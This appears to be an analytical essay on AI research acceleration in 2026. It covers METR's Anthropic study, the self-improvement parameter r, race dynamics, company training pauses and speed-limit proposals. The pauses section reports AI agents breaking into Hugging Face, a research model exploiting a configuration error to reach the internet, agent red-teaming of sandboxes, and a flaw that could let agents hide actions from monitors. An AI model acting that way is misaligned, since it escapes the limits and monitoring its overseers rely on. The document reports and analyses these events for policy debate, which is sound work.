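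A delay of 15 months would matter to anyone planning for next year, but it would hardly affect a plan for 2035. Suppose instead that benchmark horizons double every four months and real-work horizons every eight. After 20 months, the gap would have grown from 33-fold to almost 190-fold, and forecasts based on the benchmark would get worse every year.

Naam acknowledges that rapid growth soon overcomes a constant gap, since even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. His stronger claim is that the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's models grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied.

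OpenAI's figures for March and October partly support him. The rough calculation in the table below fits a METR-style curve to each month's two success rates, treating the two groups as tasks that take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

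The 50% success horizon inside OpenAI grew faster than METR's trend of doubling every seven months, but slower than METR's trend since 2024. The 80% horizon barely grew. The curve of success rate against task length became flatter (k fell from 1.0 to 0.66) because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

The growth at lower success rates doesn't depend on the curve. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So the task length at which they succeeded 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started delegating easier work.

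The 80% estimate is much weaker because it lies far below two hours, where the shorter group of tasks begins. If agents had succeeded on 31% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculation would have put the 80% horizon at 32 minutes, twice as long. The estimate is a poor guide to growth because it can rise when agents do worse. Naam's 16 minutes matches the table partly by luck, since he adjusted the success rates and this calculation uses unadjusted ones.

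Agents can also be useful at a low success rate, because a researcher who can quickly check an answer and try again may save a lot of time even when the first attempt often fails. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes a poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. These researchers work for the company that makes the model, so their preference isn't independent evidence.

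To find out whether the gap is widening, a company would have to test every new model on the same tasks. It could use a random sample of its researchers' requests, saved with the code and data as they were at the time. If time horizons on these tasks doubled as fast as METR's, the benchmark's growth rate would be right, though its level would still be wrong. If they doubled more slowly, the benchmark would be overstating progress on that work.

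Timing OpenAI's researchers on some of METR's tasks, and METR's testers on some of OpenAI's, could show where the difference in level comes from and would replace the guess of "up to ten times" with a measurement. It would also help to know how often a human colleague completes the same requests without asking for clarification, because people may find 80% hard to reach too. METR has been working on more realistic tests, and Naam mentions that it published a new report on the problem on the day his critique appeared.

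## METR's study of AI speeding up research at Anthropic

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. If that help keeps growing, capability could keep rising even if compute or spending grows more slowly. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. The most detailed evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI.

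### What METR saw

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code counts, and its spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

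According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR alone decided what to conclude, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests and remove any non-public information before publication. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only tell readers where the missing evidence mattered, and it admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

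### How much faster the index rose

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends partly on models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace, according to thezvi's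 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

The confidence interval covers only errors in each model's score, which leaves out much of the uncertainty, including the choice of models and the way the index turns test results into points. Suppose a new model solves ten problems that its predecessor couldn't. How much better it is depends on how much harder those problems were than the ones the old model solved. Any index therefore depends on an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, and Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of them fit the data about equally well.

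METR's overall judgement was therefore less precise than the figure of 1.9. Most of the team settled on "around twice", but they wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and some of their colleagues disagreed.

The public ECI index shows no comparable doubling for the industry. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose only slightly faster than Epoch AI's trend since April 2024. METR's estimate could therefore be right for Anthropic but too high for AI as a whole. METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary catch-up look like acceleration.

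The AECI also measures performance on tasks that a computer or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the speed-up may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks than to those Epoch uses. However, METR notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

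### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

METR had Anthropic's figures, so it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause progress to speed up. Training compute may still have been growing, but growth at the old rate can't explain the change. This counts against the idea that an unusually large training run for Mythos explains all of it.

It also makes the result more surprising. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. Their product then grows 15-fold a year. To double the pace of capability gains, it would have to grow 225-fold (15 squared). If compute still grew only fivefold, efficiency would have to grow 45-fold. METR argues without these numbers that, because returns diminish and progress depends on compute, a large acceleration would probably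 take a remarkable increase in some other input.

METR guesses that AI labour accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", as quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

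So far, AI mostly assists human researchers. Brinsa relays one researcher's account that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so the team never ran some experiments. With AI's help, the team now tests many more ideas. METR also heard of early signs that AI would soon make larger contributions on its own.

Staff put their own gains much higher than twofold. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed it, and had cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

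Even if the staff are right, the company won't improve its models 12 times as fast. Suppose researchers spend half the time between an idea and a result waiting for training runs. If they do the rest of the work 12 times as fast, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

Code counts have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies a large gain. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that each researcher's output more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with him, and the assumption about quality is hard to check from outside. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush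 of METR examined public data on discoveries over time in cybersecurity, maths and algorithms. These data are a useful complement to code counts because they measure results instead of effort.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, though it didn't list money among the possible bottlenecks. It isn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

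### Anthropic's account of its own speed

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less sure of this than before because models were scoring near the top of its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026), so those tests could no longer measure further improvement.

The private version, which METR read, was more tentative. Its central estimate of the acceleration factor was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but concludes that the public report understated the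 acceleration under way.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

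If the redacted methods would speed up rivals, publishing them could make the problem worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies to a given deletion. A regulator with the right to read the full report in confidence could check METR's reasoning without revealing the methods to competitors.

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing within weeks. On 10 November, the company told prospective investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models.

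### When the loop would sustain itself

A company could double its pace of progress and then stay at that rate without accelerating further. AI would keep accelerating its own progress only if each improvement sped up research enough to make up for the next one being harder to find.

Researchers describe this balance with a number called r, which is how many times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Software quality here means how much useful AI work a developer gets from a fixed set of chips, so doubling it lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers.

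Now suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. If r is 1.2, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, for quality to double again. Each doubling therefore takes about 1.78 times as much research as the last. But twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes 1.78/2, or about 0.89, times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last.

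The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 times | 100% longer | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 19% longer | 6 years |
| 1.0 | 2.00 times | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 11% shorter | 19 months |

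If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At 1.2, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into 28 months, which is impossible, so some limit would have to end the process. Below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer. An r of 0.8 would still improve software about a thousandfold in six years with no new chips, so progress would be far from a plateau even though the loop doesn't sustain itself.

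The assumption that AI does all the research doesn't hold yet. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. As long as people still do essential parts of the work, doubling the quality of the software doesn't double the rate of research, so r has to be higher than 1 for the loop to sustain itself.

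### Estimates of r and the shortage of experiments

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) did this for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring research input by the number of human researchers. It found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. In the paper's model, the first AI that could do all the research might then lead to dramatically better systems within months.

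The inputs to this estimate are uncertain enough to change the answer. Bengio and colleagues cite two- to sixfold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency. With that range, r is between 1 and 2.6 if research input doubles every year, and between 0.5 and 1.3 if it quadruples. Counting only researchers may underestimate the growth in research input, because companies have also been giving each researcher more chips for experiments.

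The main objection to the model is that those chips limit experiments. A million AI researchers can think of ideas quickly, but a fixed stock of chips can run only so many tests at once. Suppose that doubling software quality speeds up research by only 50%, because experiments have to wait for chips. At an r of 1.2, each doubling would then take 19% longer than the last instead of 11% less time, and r would have to exceed 1.7 for the loop to sustain itself.

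Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more of them. They give a similar answer to the worry that each new model takes months to train. These workarounds are plausible, but a small experiment is useful only if its result still holds for a large model.

That isn't always so, because some methods help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one four times as efficient. If a company discovered the method while its runs were small and then used far more compute, it would measure a fourfold gain. Part of that gain would have come from the extra compute, which wouldn't be available with fixed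 hardware, so the measured r would be too high.

Davidson thinks this error is small because he guesses companies compare each new model with a fairly recent one. In another made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company should also test its 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP. If the result matches what the 2025 methods would achieve with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

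A drop from 3.3 to 2.5 reduces the number of doublings from about 1.7 to 1.3. Since r depends on that number, an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that r is below 1, but they show that a modest correction can matter when r is close to that threshold. Only the companies have the data that would settle the size of the correction, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

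### The evidence against a runaway loop

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that rising costs make a runaway loop less likely. According to Noahpinion's summary of their work, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also fitted an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

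An increase in the research needed for each doubling of quality can't settle the question, though, because it occurs in every row of the table above, including the one in which progress runs away. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more research than the last. The loop fades if the research needed more than doubles each time. Total spending is also an imperfect measure of research input, since it covers chips and salaries, whose prices change.

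In his September essay, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even with fully autonomous AI. He cited OpenAI's data, in which agents reliably completed only short research tasks. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration, and argued that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace because the remaining problems are harder.

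METR's report, published six weeks later, is evidence of acceleration at one company. It doesn't refute Naam's estimate, because AI can contribute a great deal to research today even if the loop isn't strong. For example, Anthropic could double the number of AI agents working on research by paying for more chips. That spending would speed up research even if no model had built a better one. Measuring the loop requires knowing how much each improvement in the models speeds up research when the number of chips stays the same, and the public version of METR's report doesn't contain that figure.

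The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the sceptics underestimate how well AI research suits AI. In the passage Noahpinion quotes, he compares it to maths, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems in about three years. In both fields, a computer can check the answers and a persistent worker can find many easy gains. He reckons that an automated researcher, working ten times faster than a person and around the clock, would do about 50 times as much work per week. The comparison with maths is weakest on the time and computing needed to check results. A program can check a proof with little of either, but testing whether a new training method works on the largest models may take weeks on thousands of chips.

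A second year of data would help show which of these views is right. If Anthropic's index keeps rising at the new rate, AI has raised the speed of progress once. If the rate keeps increasing while compute grows no faster, a self-sustaining loop becomes much more likely. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased further, but the public can't examine this evidence.

### What faster research adds to the case for scaling

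The study strengthens the expectation that capability will keep rising over the next year or so. Anthropic already had several models better than those it sold, and METR found no technical obstacle that looked likely to stop the rise. The study is much weaker evidence about 2030, because it covers one company over one year and can't show where r lies.

It also suggests that capability depends less on ever-larger training runs than the scaling laws implied. In the earlier calculation, if efficiency grew 45-fold a year, progress would stay above its old pace even if training compute stopped growing. That is too optimistic to plan around, because researchers need chips to discover new methods, and some methods work only at large scale. But if growth in training compute only slowed, AI-assisted research could plausibly make up some of the difference.

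AI's speedup of research couldn't make up for a collapse in funding so easily. AI systems that do research need the same expensive chips as training runs, so if investors withdrew, Anthropic would have to cut back on both AI research labor and training.

The study also doesn't support the claim that nobody could stop scaling. People at Anthropic still direct the research, and the AI that speeds it up runs on computers the company controls. Outsiders are in a worse position to stop it because they learn about each advance late. A government that watched only released models could have missed the speed-up METR found. By the time a model is released, Anthropic's staff might already be using its successor to build the next one.

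## The 2026 pauses and whether developers can choose to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their AI training in 2026, for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. It is less clear whether the whole industry, in every country able to build frontier models, could pause for long enough to matter.

### Why rivals might not stop

In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the classic argument that each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that bans it only makes sure somebody else gets it first (quoted in Noahpinion). AI companies face the same pressure on a shorter timescale. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that pauses even briefly can lose its lead. In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", according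 to Quartz.

A long pause would also get harder to enforce. If algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $37 million in three years, even if chips get no cheaper. Many more organisations could then afford it. (The leading companies produce some of those efficiency gains themselves, so a real halt to their research would slow the fall in cost.)

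Governments have their own reasons to want AI development to continue. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that the first country with very powerful AI could get its way on everything and remain dominant indefinitely. They doubt this is technically possible, but a government that believes it is would still want its own companies to keep developing AI.

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, is slightly less pessimistic than Vinge. He thinks people could slow AI progress if they were frightened enough, but could never stop it completely. He also thinks a slowdown would achieve little, because if AI is going to start improving itself explosively in 2032, halving the rate of progress would only postpone that to 2037.

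### Few companies, and some precedents

However, two companies can agree on something more easily than 50 can, and very few organisations can train a frontier model. They all depend on the same few chip and memory makers. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead that the others will struggle to catch up.

People have also held back from valuable technologies before. Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* lists examples including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering, and a vaccine against strep A bacteria. US regulators kept the vaccine out of human trials for decades, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. AI Impacts, a research group Grace co-founded, later studied some of her examples in more detail.

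Two of her cases show how restraint can work and how it can fail. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories complied, and the following year scientists met at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety precautions and let most of the work resume. The pause was short and had a clear purpose, and few people stood to lose money. Most countries gave up biological weapons under a 1972 treaty, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons programme after signing it.

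None of these technologies was earning its developers anything close to OpenAI's or Anthropic's current revenue. Grace acknowledged that some of the weapons on her list might not be very useful. The cases show that people don't always build whatever would give them an advantage, but they are weaker evidence about whether companies would give up a product that millions of customers already pay for.

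### How fear of a shared disaster changes the race

Suppose two companies each have to choose between slowing down and racing, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how much company A values each outcome. Company B faces the same choice with the roles reversed.

| Company A's choice | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if the winner escapes any disaster | 4 | 1 |
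| Race, if the winner shares the disaster | 2 | 1 |

The first two rows form a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed down. Trust wouldn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would slow down.

If the third row replaces the second, racing is still A's best reply to a racing rival, but if B slows down, A prefers to slow down too (3 instead of 2). Once each company expects the other to slow down, neither has a reason to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, and the companies can get stuck in the bad one because each expects the other to race.

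If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p to A on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing down is therefore the better choice when A thinks B is more likely than not to slow down (p above one half).

The difference between 4 and 2 may just reflect how likely each company thinks a disaster is. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if it goes well and nothing if it ends in a disaster that hits the winner too. With a 50% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 2 on average. With a 10% chance it is worth 3.6, and the company is back in the prisoner's dilemma. The switch comes at 25%. Two companies can therefore agree about everything except the danger and still be playing different games, and fear of disaster only helps prevent a race if both have it. If A puts the chance of disaster at 50% and B puts it at 10%, B will race whatever A does. A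 knows this, so A races as well.

A slowdown is harder to achieve with more companies. Suppose one company that keeps racing is enough to spoil the slowdown for everybody, and each rival has an independent 90% chance of slowing down. A company with one rival can be 90% confident that its rival will slow down, but a company with seven rivals can be only 48% confident that all of them will, which is too low to make slowing down worthwhile in this game.

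A law can solve the problem in either version. If it penalizes racing by more than one point, slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Repetition can also help, because a company that breaks an agreement in the prisoner's dilemma gains one point in that round but loses two in every later round if its rival stops cooperating. This deters a company only if others will notice the cheating, and if cheating once can't put it so far ahead that there are no later rounds. The second condition is doubtful because AI that builds better AI could give a company that kind of lead.

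Patell and Guest find similar problems with promises between states. They study a different promise, that the United States wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, but the same obstacles apply here. A country may keep its word while the temptation is small and break it once it has become much stronger. Its leaders may also be replaced or change their minds. A government can try to prove its good faith by making a sacrifice, but one with bad intentions might make the same sacrifice and wait if the eventual prize is large enough. On the other hand, a state that seems to be getting far ahead may provoke its rivals into attacking first, which is one more reason to think that racing alone is worth less than 4.

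### What the companies stopped

Security failures prompted the summer and September pauses. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

| Period in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks |
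| August | Anthropic | Reinforcement learning on higher-risk tasks | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| From November | Anthropic | Start of pre-training for its next model | At least 6 weeks |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

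During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI fixed them, cut off internet access and restarted training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both organizations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

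Anthropic's delay was different because no incident forced it. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the new model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

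The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than that implies. The company was already short of computing capacity for its customers, so it could use any chips it didn't need for pre-training to serve them. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed several unflattering explanations for the August pauses: the companies might be trying to shut out competitors, to rein in their spending before selling shares, or to cope with a lack of compute. He also took seriously the possibility that what they saw frightened them. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart because each would lead to the same pause.

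Meanwhile, developers kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI released two models in its 6.2 series. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. It adds that Anthropic has paused further general releases of frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Releases are an imperfect guide to current training, but METR was still gathering its evidence of faster progress at Anthropic when Amodei called for a slowdown, according to ETV Bharat.

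The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks despite competition. They don't test whether the whole industry can slow down, because no two leading companies have agreed to stop at the same time, and no outsider had the power to keep either company stopped. In November, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A company that objects to this disadvantage probably won't pause alone often or for long.

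### How Amodei changed his position

In April 2025 Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". In January 2026 he still called the arrival of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short. By June Amodei wanted governments to have the power to intervene when a company deployed a dangerous system, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he described political institutions as very slow.

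During the summer, some employees of the leading companies called for slower development under the name "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei adapted their phrase for the title of his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he says that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gives two reasons: AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face attack convinced him that a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could do catastrophic damage.

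He says he rejected earlier calls for a pause because nobody could have done much with the extra time in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in interesting ways, so he thinks researchers could make good use of another year or two. This is the best available answer to Smith's point that a slowdown only postpones the trouble, because the value of five more years depends on whether researchers learn how to control the systems that come next. Smith doubts that they would, because he expects explosive progress to outpace alignment research immediately.

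The essay proposes three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that somebody can check whether they keep their promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. The second is legally awkward, as Amodei admits, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Companies would need the government's help to slow down together.

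Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but a company can claim to be slowing down while it keeps training in private, which is why Amodei's plan puts the evaluators first.

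Amodei no longer treats the speed of AI development as fixed, but he still believes nobody can prevent the technology from arriving. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Opponents on both sides

Donald Trump refused to back a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him. In the table's terms, he sees a 4 where Amodei sees a 2. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that developers should make it safe by working in the open. Nvidia also sells most AI chips, and a slowdown would reduce those sales. Other critics distrust the people who would enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning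 the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam expects large companies to write the rules and keep small ones out.

Amodei's condition about China makes an international deal harder. He says that a slowdown mustn't let China overtake the United States, and he supports limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Seen from Beijing, that is an offer to slow down together while staying permanently behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies to the China objection from the American side: the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, with or without an agreement. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

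Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also quotes two researchers at the AI Futures Project, who argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. If so, inspectors who approve models one by one may only legitimize dangerous work.

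A slowdown may harm AI's business customers less than its opponents fear. The opinion article in The National argues that most companies still make shallow use of the AI they have, so they would benefit from time to reorganise their work around it. But the developers and chip makers, who would have to agree to a slowdown, would lose money.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

Governments have so far preferred voluntary commitments to binding limits. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force, so it adds no penalty for racing. It could still help if the auditors are competent, because in the shared-disaster version of the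 game each company needs credible information about what the others are doing.

A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The reporting channel doesn't limit anyone's training either. Its main value may be that both governments learn about accidents from the same evidence, since they can't both fear a danger that only one of them has seen. OpenAI's September proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, goes further and calls for the United States to lead work on international standards with common measurements.

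### Proposals for a speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI published plans to make restraint depend less on goodwill. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

How much a wait slows development depends on its length. As a rough example, suppose a company has doubled its pace and now finishes a new model every 90 days, using each one immediately to build the next. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to at most 104 days, so the company would still improve its models about 1.7 times as fast as before the doubling. A 90-day wait could stretch the cycle to 180 days and cancel the doubling. In practice, both waits would slow the company less than this, because researchers could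 keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

OpenAI proposed limiting the capability of the models themselves. Before crossing each capability threshold, companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough, starting with the ability to monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the proposal sets conditions for continuing rather than a plan to stop.

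OpenAI wants perplexity to be one of the measures that define the thresholds. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pre-training loss. Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2, equivalent to choosing among roughly seven equally likely tokens.

Perplexity alone would be a poor basis for limiting AI progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's newly published figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress that came from reasoning models. Companies also split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. The figures do show large improvements since GPT-5.3. This is better evidence than any model's price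 that more pre-training can still improve models, although Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it.

Either plan would need a law to bind unwilling companies. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders want an AI bill. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a cool reception from the White House. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

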